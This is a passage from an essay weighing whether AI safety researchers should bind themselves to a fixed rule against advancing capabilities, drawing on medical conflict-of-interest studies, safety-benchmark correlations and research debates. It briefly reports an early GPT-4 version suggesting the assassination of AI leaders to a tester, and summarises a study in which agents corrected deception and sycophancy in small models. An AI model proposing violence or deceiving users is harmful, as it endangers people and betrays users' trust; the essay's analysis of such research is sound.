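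Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2017) examined limits on sales visits to practising doctors. They compared 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centres in five states with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere from 2006 to 2012, measuring how each group's prescribing of 262 drugs changed when a centre introduced its policy. As Psychiatric News (2017) reported, a promoted drug's share of prescriptions in its class fell by 1.67 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), while the share of a drug not promoted this way rose by 0.84 points (0.54 to 1.14). A promoted drug with 20% of the prescriptions in its class would drop to a little over 18%.

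The results varied considerably around the averages. The change was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes, but for promoted drugs it was significant at only nine of the 19 centres. Larkin and his colleagues noted that the centres' policies differed widely, which may explain why only some had a clear effect.

Neither team assigned the restrictions at random. A medical school that bans gifts may already have sceptical teachers, and its students may hear a lot about drug companies' tactics apart from the ban. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between institutions, but not a change in attitudes that happened at the same time as the policy. Sales representatives also provide information, so doctors who see fewer of them may prescribe fewer new drugs because they know less about those drugs. A fall in prescribing doesn't show that the earlier prescriptions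 were self-serving, or that patients are better off. The NIH, the US government's medical research agency, quoted a comment on the study that the effect on patients' health still needed to be assessed.

Even if the restrictions caused the whole change, they differ from a ban on capabilities work because they remove an influence on doctors' judgement but leave doctors free to prescribe whatever they think best. The equivalent for a safety researcher would be a rule against accepting a company's money, which would still let her judge each project on its merits. A ban on capabilities work is more like forbidding doctors to prescribe any new drug, which would prevent prescriptions written to please a sales representative but also those that patients needed.

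### Is it enough to disclose the conflict?

Most institutions prefer disclosure, a milder remedy than prohibition. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest require people to disclose them. The journalist James Surowiecki suggested that institutions favour disclosure because it "requires no substantive change".

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Students estimated the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. The experimenters paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the estimate was accurate and others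 when it was too high, and told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

| | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict seemed to discount the advice more, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested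 $236,137 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394.

Much of this exaggeration was probably deliberate. The advisers' private estimates of the jars were almost the same whether or not the conflict was disclosed ($16.95 and $16.79), so disclosure changed what they told other people much more than what they believed. A safety researcher may instead have persuaded herself that her project is harmless, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether disclosing her salary would make that self-deception better or worse.

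Later experiments have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some of them, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect in another experiment with coin jars. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

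Evidence from medicine also favours restrictions over disclosure. The systematic review *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* includes a study by Marissa King and Peter Bearman, who used prescription records from more than 200,000 American doctors. Their results suggest that limits on gifts slowed the uptake of new drugs more than disclosure policies did. This comparison is observational too, and slower uptake is an improvement only if doctors had been adopting the drugs too readily.

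A more basic limitation of disclosure is that it warns other people, such as clients or patients, and doesn't protect someone from her own bias when she is deciding for herself. Colleagues of the researcher with the job offer could discount her claim that the project is safe, but she would still take the job.

### How rules fail

One weakness of rules is that people avoid whatever would bring them under the rule. Cain reports that where disclosure might work, advisers can respond to a disclosure requirement by avoiding the technical conditions that trigger it, even when this leaves them worse off. A researcher who has sworn off "capabilities research" could choose a post with "evaluation" in its title and do much the same work. How much harm this does depends on what people switch to. In Larkin's study, prescriptions moved towards drugs that salesmen weren't promoting, which was presumably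 what the medical centres wanted. But a safety researcher who leaves a project covered by her rule for a more harmful one outside it has made things worse.

Another weakness is that people may abandon a fixed prohibition after breaking it once. Baumeister's evidence for this concerns total abstinence from temptations such as drugs, and it may not apply to a career decision that somebody makes every few years. But the risk is probably greater for a personal rule than for an institutional one, because a researcher's private rule lasts only as long as she intends to keep it. If a doctor at Davis accepts a mug, the ban remains in force and her hospital can still discipline her.

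Institutions can also have rules that few people follow. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* argues that policies work only if staff know about them and somebody enforces them. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institutions' policies, and practice often differed from what the policies required.

### From doctors to AI researchers

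A hospital that bans gifts wants its doctors to comply, and it can punish those who don't. A safety researcher who adopts a ban on capabilities work usually has nobody to enforce it. If she works for a frontier company, her employer may well prefer her to break the rule, and her colleagues may not know that she has one. She would therefore probably achieve less with a personal resolution than the medical evidence suggests.

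Doctors also know when they have accepted a gift, even if they disagree about whether a pen could influence anyone. But a researcher who trains a model to criticise another model's answers can sincerely disagree with her colleagues about whether she has advanced capabilities. This makes it much easier to relabel her project as something the rule allows than to relabel a gift.

Complying may also require a safety researcher to give up far more than a doctor. A doctor who turns down a drug company's lunch can go on treating patients, with the same salary and the same range of drugs. A safety researcher may have to turn down the job, along with the pay, the colleagues and any good she would have done there. Accounting offers a closer parallel. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients, which gave them a reason to overlook errors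 in the accounts. Regulators eventually intervened to separate the two functions. The firms had far more to lose than the doctor, but they could still do the audits that the public relied on. A ban on advancing capabilities would have a similar advantage only if the research that safety depends on could continue without the work the ban forbids.

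## Can "advancing capabilities" be defined sharply enough for a fixed rule?

What a ban covers determines both whether safety research could continue under it and how well it protects against motivated reasoning. If a researcher has to use the judgement she distrusts to decide what counts as capabilities work, motivated reasoning returns at that step. So the ban has to define that work by facts she can't easily reinterpret, preferably ones other people can check.

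### One project, two honest descriptions

The researcher in the opening example could say that her critic model helps human supervisors catch errors they would otherwise miss. A product manager at the company could say that its automatic feedback will improve the main model on problems too hard for human graders. Both descriptions are true, but only the second sounds like capabilities work.

Her field is scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Some of its papers contain both descriptions. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives the example of a 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate one another. The proposal presented debate as a way for AI to learn complicated human goals, and also described how it could make image classification more accurate.

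Experts disagree about which research counts as advancing capabilities, even when they have no job at stake. Guest and colleagues listed kinds of research that they thought would reduce large risks much more than it would make AI useful, and some of their reviewers disputed the examples. Guest and colleagues also warn that people who want to advance capabilities may describe their work as safety research to get funding. A coworker who questioned these people might find that everything they said was accurate.

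### Measuring the side effects

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed replacing such arguments with experiments. A researcher applies her method to a model, then tests the model on a safety measure and on general tasks. If the model does better only on the safety measure, she has improved safety alone, but if it does better on both, her method has a capabilities externality. They ask researchers to report both results.

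They illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike its training data. Image models that classify ordinary pictures more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unusual ones, so a researcher can make apparent safety progress just by building a more accurate model. But some methods improve anomaly detection and leave accuracy about the same.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers improve the balance between safety and capabilities or, to be more cautious, avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Only the more cautious standard could serve as a bright line. Experiments can't settle whether five extra points on an honesty test are worth one extra point on a mathematics test, so a researcher judging the balance would have to rely on her own judgment.

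Even under the cautious standard, somebody has to choose the tests and decide how large a gain counts. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a new method raises its true accuracy to 72%. If the two scores come from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000) = 2.0 percentage points

If the error is as large as the gain, a researcher would find no statistically significant improvement about five times in six. She could reduce the error by using more questions or giving both models the same ones. But if she hopes to find no externality, she has a reason to settle for the small test. The standard works as a bright line only if someone else fixes the benchmarks, sample size and threshold before she starts.

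She also needs an answer before she takes the job, but she could run the experiment only afterwards. To find out whether her criticisms would make the main model more capable, she would have to train a model on them, which is the step she was worried about. A trial on a small model would do little harm, but the result might not hold for a large one.

### What the safety benchmarks measure

Hendrycks and Mazeika were later part of the larger group that wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether the models that score well on common safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting gains in capabilities as progress on safety.

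They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighting of the benchmarks that separates the models most. The capabilities score of model *i* is its weighted total,

Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

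where each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each w is the weight of that benchmark. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores.

Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

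| Safety area | Correlation with capabilities, chat models, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 62.1% and 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Knowledge of ethics | 82.2% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Resisting the urge to agree with the user | −66.8% |
| Avoiding social bias | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Older attacks that alter or select difficult text | 45.8% to 81.5% |
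| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −87.5% to −81.1% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capabilities, and those for scalable oversight did so as much as those in any other area. If the researcher in the example cited better answers on those tests as evidence that her critic model worked, she would mainly be showing that the models had become more capable.

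The results also make it risky to draw the line by research area. Hendrycks and Woodside named adversarial robustness as a field with little or no capabilities externality. The jailbreak results fit that view, but the results for older attacks do not. Ren and colleagues suggest that the older tests may have measured something separate from capabilities in earlier models and stopped doing so as models improved. A list of permitted topics would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would give researchers a chance to argue for the topics they like.

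However, a high correlation doesn't prove that a particular project advances capabilities. One benchmark in the study, the Brier score, combines a model's accuracy with its calibration, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare techniques on a single model. Making one model less overconfident could improve its Brier score without adding to its general capabilities. To classify her own project, a researcher still needs the before-and-after experiment that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

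The study covers models from 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations may well differ for the much stronger models built since. It also leaves out interpretability and anomaly detection, which had no well-established benchmarks. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep to a norm about how to use a benchmark, because researchers had abandoned similar norms before. For example, some measures in early research on how well image models cope with blurred or damaged pictures adjusted for general capabilities, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

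### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably fail a strict test for externalities. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them can make it generally more intelligent. They suggest teaching models lasting human values instead of people's preferences about particular tasks. Similarly, a researcher who wants models to be truthful could work on honesty and calibration but not accuracy, which is plainly a capability.

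The training of GPT-4 suggests how one might divide human feedback in the same way. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, then to make it less harmful. A tester who used the model between the two rounds said it tried to satisfy any request. When he pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. A rule could forbid the first round and allow the second, which was unlikely to raise the model's score in mathematics.

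But OpenAI could hardly have sold a chatbot that recommended assassinations. Guest and colleagues note that developers use a system more widely when its risks are lower, and that profits from one system fund the next. The second round may therefore have sped up AI development considerably even if it added nothing to the model's abilities. Before-and-after benchmark tests would miss this effect, and a rule that counted it would classify nearly all successful safety work at a company as capabilities work.

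People also disagree about how large such effects are. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on human feedback, but added that such research isn't automatically beneficial and should address real alignment problems. One critic commented on the post that human feedback was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The reply was that human feedback had brought only a modest improvement over an earlier model, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well.

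One participant in the exchange, who was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, took it to be 2–5% of total investment and guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. People could accept this estimate and still disagree about whether human feedback breaks the rule, because some might consider two weeks negligible while others might think every week counts.

### Interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities

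Interpretability researchers study how models work internally and usually don't change them, so the before-and-after experiment would show no externality. If their work advances capabilities, it does so later, when someone else uses the findings to design a better model.

The usual example is Hyena, an alternative to attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate each word of a text to the others. The amount of computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers at Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of these models that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes how this work inspired the designers of H3, an architecture intended to handle long texts with less computation, and then those of Hyena, which built on H3.

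*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli et al., 2023) used small tests of recall and induction, based on interpretability research, to work out which properties of attention a replacement would need if it were to use less compute. Poli and colleagues acknowledged that their work "would not have been possible without" such research.

Guest and colleagues reply that it would be surprising if such spillovers had a large effect overall. Many people are already trying to build more capable systems, so an accidental contribution from safety research should add little. The acknowledgement also shows only that Hyena's designers found the research inspiring, and they might have thought of the same tests without it. But frontier companies don't publish everything they do, so outsiders may not hear about other cases.

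No rule based only on a project's purpose or immediate effect would have stopped the induction-heads research. Leake's rule against publication would have, but it would also have kept many harmless findings from people who could use them for safety. Anthropic's researchers could not have known which of their results would interest the designers of a new architecture.

Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to defend. An evaluator who checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't change the model either. In the 2024 data, more capable models nearly always had more dangerous knowledge, but measuring or removing that knowledge doesn't add to it.

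Evaluations are hard to classify under a fixed rule. To learn the most a model can do, evaluators may have to give it tools and write software that lets it work through a long task, and other people can use that software too. One participant in the debate has suggested that a published safety test of GPT-4 may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, an early program that let language models act on their own, but thought the test probably sped up this work by no more than a few weeks, since others were building similar programs anyway. A narrow rule could allow the tests and forbid releasing the software.

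### AI systems that do alignment research

By 2026, AI systems were doing some alignment research themselves, which takes much the same abilities as other AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

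For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had only one attempt and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

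Chen and colleagues tested general capabilities to make sure that correcting the fault didn't damage the model, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika were concerned about capability gains. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, so a method that improved all three could pass. The same tests could enforce a rule against externalities only if somebody also set an upper limit on improvement.

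An upper limit would still apply only to the models that the agents trained, and the agents themselves may matter more. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a survey of earlier research and a forum for sharing results. In one trial, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect safety score with the survey, and 20.7% without it. In another, they closed 23.3% with the forum and 17.1% without it. These were single runs, so the differences may be partly luck. But neither tool is specific to safety. Chen and colleagues have released their code, and if somebody replaced the safety benchmarks with coding tests, the same agents would be doing capabilities research with the same survey and forum.

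In a further experiment, researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The experiment covered only the ten faults. Still, a company that can get one model to train a stronger one to behave well has made some progress towards getting it to do so for any purpose.

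OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats the overlap between safety and capabilities research as a reason to build an automated AI researcher, since it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern, which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The agents mostly write code, give technical help and monitor experiments, and do very little high-level planning. A safety researcher who makes the agents better at repairing failed experiments helps everyone at the company who runs experiments.

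A rule might distinguish between using these agents and improving them. Asking an existing agent to look for a cure for deception would count as use, and training a more capable agent would count as improvement. This distinction is clearer than asking whether the work is about safety, but the survey and the forum fall between use and improvement. Chen and colleagues used an existing model and apparently got better results from it by organising its work well.

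Better research agents may also help capabilities more than alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people can't easily check, so agents could make serious mistakes that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues expect feedback on capabilities to be easier to get than feedback on alignment. If they are right, a researcher who improves these agents only for safety could still advance capabilities more than any of the other projects discussed here.

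### Purpose, effect or employer

A rule can define "advancing capabilities" by the purpose of the work, its measured effect or the researcher's employer. The table applies each definition to the difficult cases and to one project that is plainly capabilities research.

| Project | Purpose | Measured effect | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic model that also helps train a frontier company's main model | Allowed if oversight is the real aim | Forbidden if the main model's general scores rise | Forbidden |
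| Teaching a frontier company's chatbot to refuse harmful requests | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Study of induction heads at a frontier company | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Tests for dangerous abilities at an independent institute | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agents for alignment research, built at a frontier company | Allowed | Depends on whether the test covers the agents | Forbidden |
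| Cheaper way to train large models, invented at a university | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

A purpose rule can allow all five safety projects in the table, but breaches of it are the hardest to recognise. Also asking about regret, as Soares's exemption does, doesn't help, because people can sincerely regret the speed of AI progress while contributing to it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down.

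If an outsider sets the tests, it is easy to tell when someone has broken a rule based on measured effects on capabilities. Such a rule covers accidental gains that a rule based on the purpose of the work would allow. But it also forbids some useful projects that cannot avoid a gain, and it does not cover harm that comes through publication or commercial success.

An employer rule is the easiest to check, but it excludes four of the five safety projects because of where they take place, even though a researcher could do some of them elsewhere. It also permits the university project, which most clearly advances capabilities. Even this rule needs some definitions. Of the three people who studied the automated researchers, Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley, and the other two have posts or fellowships at Anthropic. The rule would cover Wen only if it counted collaboration as well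 as salary. But a researcher can settle such questions before anyone makes her an offer, by listing the companies and kinds of connection the rule covers.

Companies, like individuals, can switch to work that a restriction doesn't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI was not trying to reduce its total research, so this shift doesn't mean the policy failed.

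A purpose rule would be easier to check if it used the project's official measure of success instead of the researcher's motives. She could ask her manager, in writing, which result would count as success. The rule would permit the critic model if the answer is the number of mistakes that supervisors catch, and forbid it if the answer is the main model's coding score. This test would work for most jobs at a frontier company, since a team that trains the next model has a different target from one that tests it for dangerous abilities. It would not work for OpenAI's automated researcher, because the company wants it to make progress on "deep learning and alignment", and a manager could truthfully name either one as the measure of success.

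## Do the arguments for fixed rules apply to capabilities work?

Murder, theft and lying are the usual examples of acts that a person should refuse however good her reasons seem. Safety researchers disagree about whether making AI more capable is another such act. Dan Hendrycks argued about this in 2023 in the comments on the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He was apparently arguing with Paul Christiano, since a third participant credited his opponent with early work on human feedback.

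### A policy stricter than the goal

Altman claimed that progress on capabilities also helped make AI systems safer. Christiano thought this was mostly a bad argument, but he also criticised people in AI safety who would avoid any safety work that improves capabilities, because he thought they would be giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

Hendrycks answered that the goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but that researchers should choose projects by aiming for minimal capabilities externalities rather than by estimating this ratio. His reasons were that the effects are uncertain, companies compete, the incentives to make models superhuman are large, and people are prone to motivated reasoning. He explicitly used the philosophers' distinction between a criterion of rightness, which here is the ratio, and a decision procedure, which here is to aim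 for minimal externalities.

His concern was a field with many researchers. If its policy were to pursue a capability whenever a researcher expects it to reduce risk later, anyone who wanted to work on capabilities would only need to believe that their work would reduce risk. His example was InstructGPT, a model that an alignment team at OpenAI trained with human feedback. He argued that this work brought ChatGPT out far earlier, which pushed Google to compete and drew billions of dollars into AI. He acknowledged that he might be unusually risk-averse and that researchers would not always meet his standard.

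Christiano replied that the ratio was the wrong goal. He would prefer ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities to one unit of safety with none, although the smaller project has the better ratio. He suggested judging work by

safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is how much safety progress it takes to make up for one unit of acceleration. The larger project is better if 10 − X is greater than 1, so if X is below 9. A policy of minimal externalities chooses the smaller project whatever X is.

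Hendrycks could accept this formula and keep his policy, since a researcher who wants to do the larger project will tend to underestimate X. But he would have to show that the policy doesn't give up too much. Christiano thought that it gave up too much, and that it applied deontology in a case where most of the good arguments for deontology fail.

He also thought Hendrycks blamed the wrong people for ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research without publicity, although a demonstration would have helped it raise money. Christiano wanted critics to object to a company deliberately creating hype, but not to safety research that makes its products more viable. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the researcher with the job offer will not control how her employer releases its models, so she has to count a careless release among the likely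 results of her work.

### Less than 1%

Christiano doubted that the externalities were large. He guessed that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by about 3%, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed AI up, so the same number of them should have a smaller effect. He expected them to speed up progress by less than 1% if they made up 10% of all researchers and none of them worried about externalities. He called this a rough argument and wanted people to check the facts of each case.

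If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, 1% faster progress brings it about five weeks closer (10 ÷ 1.01 = 9.90 years), so safety researchers lose 1% of their remaining time. If every week is equally useful to them, a rule that prevents this loss is worth having only if it reduces their output by less than 1%.

The last weeks may be more useful than the rest. In a reply to Conjecture, apparently also by Christiano, the writer guessed that work done close to a catastrophe is worth at least ten times as much as most of the work safety researchers do now. If the lost weeks were ten times as productive as an average week, the rule could reduce researchers' output by up to 10% and still be worthwhile. But the same writer thought that giving up 30% of safety topics would reduce output by much more than 30%, since people would crowd into the remaining topics. If the rule reduced output by 30%,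 safety research would have to speed up AI by more than 3% for the rule to be worthwhile. Christiano expected a 3% speedup from the same number of people working on capabilities full time.

Hendrycks would dispute the 30%, because he thinks researchers can move to topics without externalities and lose little by it. The comparison also leaves out how governments and everyone else could use five more weeks. Even so, a supporter of the externality rule has to believe either that Christiano's estimate of the acceleration is several times too low or that the rule hinders safety research very little.

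The estimate is also an average, and the third participant thought a few projects might matter far more than the rest. He suspected that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from safety researchers. Christiano answered that clever ideas have contributed little compared with spending more money on larger models. He thought any speedup caused by people worried about safety came almost entirely from their encouraging that spending, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3. Even the narrowest version of the rule would have forbidden that work, because those people were deliberately trying to advance capabilities.

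All these figures are judgements from 2023, when people did nearly all AI research themselves. Safety researchers now build agents that run experiments, as Chen and colleagues did. A tool that speeds up every project at a company can have an effect disproportionate to the number of people who built it, so the estimate may be much too low for this kind of work.

### Could the forbidden work wait?

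Christiano called the question complicated, but he had more sympathy for a rule against training larger models, or otherwise improving capabilities, to study safety problems sooner. He distinguished this from safety work that improves capabilities as a side effect, because the gain is larger when it is the purpose of the work and because researchers could usually wait until more capable models existed anyway. He added that people have a systematic incentive to overvalue being first to make an easy discovery. This comes close to the self-protection argument, although he rejects the wider rule.

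*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* (2022) defends such work. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because the results depended too much on what AGI would look like. But safety researchers can now experiment on language models. On this view, advancing capabilities early gives people more time to study the kind of system they will eventually have to control than they would have if capabilities research had started later and moved faster.

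One commenter compared two scenarios for safety researchers. In the first, they have ten years, with the right kind of AI available only for the last two. In the second, they have six years, with it available throughout. If a year of research with that AI is worth k years without it, the first scenario is worth 8 + 2k years and the second 6k, so the shorter period is better if k is greater than 2.

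Another commenter objected that this works only if advancing capabilities now makes later progress more gradual. Otherwise it only removes early years of safety research. If the six years also had the right kind of AI only for the last two, they would be worth 4 + 2k, which is always less than 8 + 2k. The case for capabilities research therefore depends on something other than research, such as the supply of computing power, limiting how fast AGI can arrive, which the commenter doubted.

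Even the work on human feedback could perhaps have waited without much loss. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* says the most convincing argument that the work had little benefit is that most of the methods built on it did not work well with GPT-3 and started working only later, so researchers could have spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models. The commenter had expected debate and similar methods to work at about a hundredth of the scale they turned out to need. Researchers who think an experiment can't wait may therefore misjudge when it will become useful, as well as how much harm it will do.

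### Paralysis

People can accept that speeding up AI is bad and still think that efforts to avoid it have gone too far. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* (2023) argues that almost anything can be described as accelerating AI, and that this is paralysing the alignment community. It says the worry spread from capabilities research to alignment research that might have other uses, and then to anything connected with AI. It quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who rated working on capabilities or funding them as maximally bad, building applications as less bad, and spreading hype as "not great".

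The essay's author accepts that governments or companies might usefully slow AI together, but thinks that individuals who withdraw delay it only slightly and seriously harm efforts to make it safe. AI companies would still exist, with fewer employees who worry about the risks and less reason to hire alignment researchers. The remaining alignment researchers would have less computing power and less access to the newest models, and the companies would be less interested in their results. Governments also listen to famous AI researchers. If everyone who worries about extinction leaves the field, the remaining experts will tell governments that there is nothing to worry about.

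Commenters attacked this last point in particular. One thought that people trust Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers who warn about the risks, partly because they don't work for a leading company. The author replied that the two researchers had become famous by publishing capabilities research, which the community now discourages. The commenter thought this would take decades to make a large difference, and that AGI would probably have arrived by then. Another commenter argued that if many talented people refused to work on capabilities, their refusal would itself change what experts believe.

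Paralysis is a stronger objection to a vague prohibition than to a bright-line rule. Someone who resolves not to speed up AI in any way has to worry about every paper, conversation and app, while someone who resolves not to take a salary from a frontier company knows exactly what she has ruled out. But if she would have made the company more careful, the employment rule has the drawbacks that the essay describes. Hendrycks also wanted to avoid prohibiting everything that might bring danger closer. He pointed out that even talking about extinction risk draws attention and investment to AI, and thought that giving up such talk would be self-defeating.

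### Judgement instead of blanket policies

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who commented on the essay, agreed that most of these downsides were real, but he thinks people should weigh each decision about research, jobs and publication separately. Someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what she is actually working on, whether she has argued for the things she meant to argue for, and whether her colleagues are changing her views in ways she wouldn't endorse.

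The essay urged most people to stop considering whether their work speeds up AI and just ask how to reduce the risk. Byrnes objected to this too, because some actions speed up AI enormously for a tiny gain in safety, and someone who never considers acceleration won't notice them. A rule to ignore acceleration and a rule never to cause it both discard information that a careful person could use.

Byrnes also described a common case in which a safety researcher loses little by holding back. If an idea is important and anyone building AGI will have to discover it, she can keep it private until somebody else publishes it, then do the work that depends on it. He often reaches this conclusion about his own ideas. He publishes some and withholds others, and finds the decisions stressful because he will never know whether they were right. He still considers deciding case by case far better than a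 blanket policy.

His admission is also the main difficulty with his method, since he can't learn whether he is biased without feedback. A new employee who asks herself whether her colleagues are indoctrinating her has to answer with the judgement they may have influenced. Asking can still help, as listing weaknesses did in the lawsuit experiments, but her questions need to be specific, such as what she worked on last month, because she will find it harder to deceive herself about the answers.

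A commenter who thought that the best alignment research is theoretical gave a different reason for caution. If the theorists are wrong and everyone follows their advice, experimental safety research slows down, but capabilities research slows down more. If they are right and people ignore them, AI development speeds up for the sake of experiments that were not very useful. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being biased, but it assumes that safety researchers substantially affect the speed of capabilities research, which Christiano's estimate contradicts.

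### Rewards for abstaining

Conjecture set its demanding standard partly because money, prestige and hype all favour capabilities work. A commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, replied that these incentives hardly affected him. He had worked at DeepMind and at an academic research centre, and listed other pressures that he expected many alignment researchers to recognise:

- discomfort at possibly contributing to the end of humanity
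- pressure and status from effective altruists and people like them, who favour safety work over capabilities work
- a preference for philosophical or mathematical puzzles over engineering
- a wish to do something important

He thought the status pressure and the wish to do something important affected him most, though the discomfort had once affected him a good deal too. He also disputed the claim that more effort goes into arguments for advancing capabilities. Among arguments addressed to safety researchers, he could find only a few short pieces for advancing capabilities, while the pieces he found for restraint were much longer.

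Another participant, who had joined OpenAI, did feel the pressure that Conjecture described. Capabilities work attracts funding and prestige more easily, and he badly wanted to believe that a catastrophe was unlikely. He and Shah may both be right about themselves, since people in the same field can have different friends, employers and hopes.

Abstaining can also protect people from blame. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggests that people feel responsible for a problem once they do something about it, and that fear makes them doubt uncertain benefits while believing in equally uncertain harms. If the researcher in the example refuses the job, she can't be accused of building a dangerous tool, and nobody will blame her for not building a useful one because nobody will know what it would have done. She could refuse mainly to keep her friends' respect and a clear conscience, then use the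 prohibition to rationalise her refusal as protecting the world.

The rewards of abstaining are unlikely to match the pay and equity in a frontier company's offer, where the equity alone can be worth more than a million dollars a year. But most safety researchers have no such offer, and many depend on the community for grants, jobs and friends. For them the rewards of abstaining may well be stronger, though nobody has measured either incentive.

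The two pressures also affect people at different times. When safety researchers debate what the rule should be, few have an offer to lose, but all can gain or lose standing, so they may write a rule that is too strict. When one of them later receives an offer, she has a motive to conclude that the rule doesn't cover it. Adopting a rule in advance protects her judgement from the offer but not from her friends' opinions.

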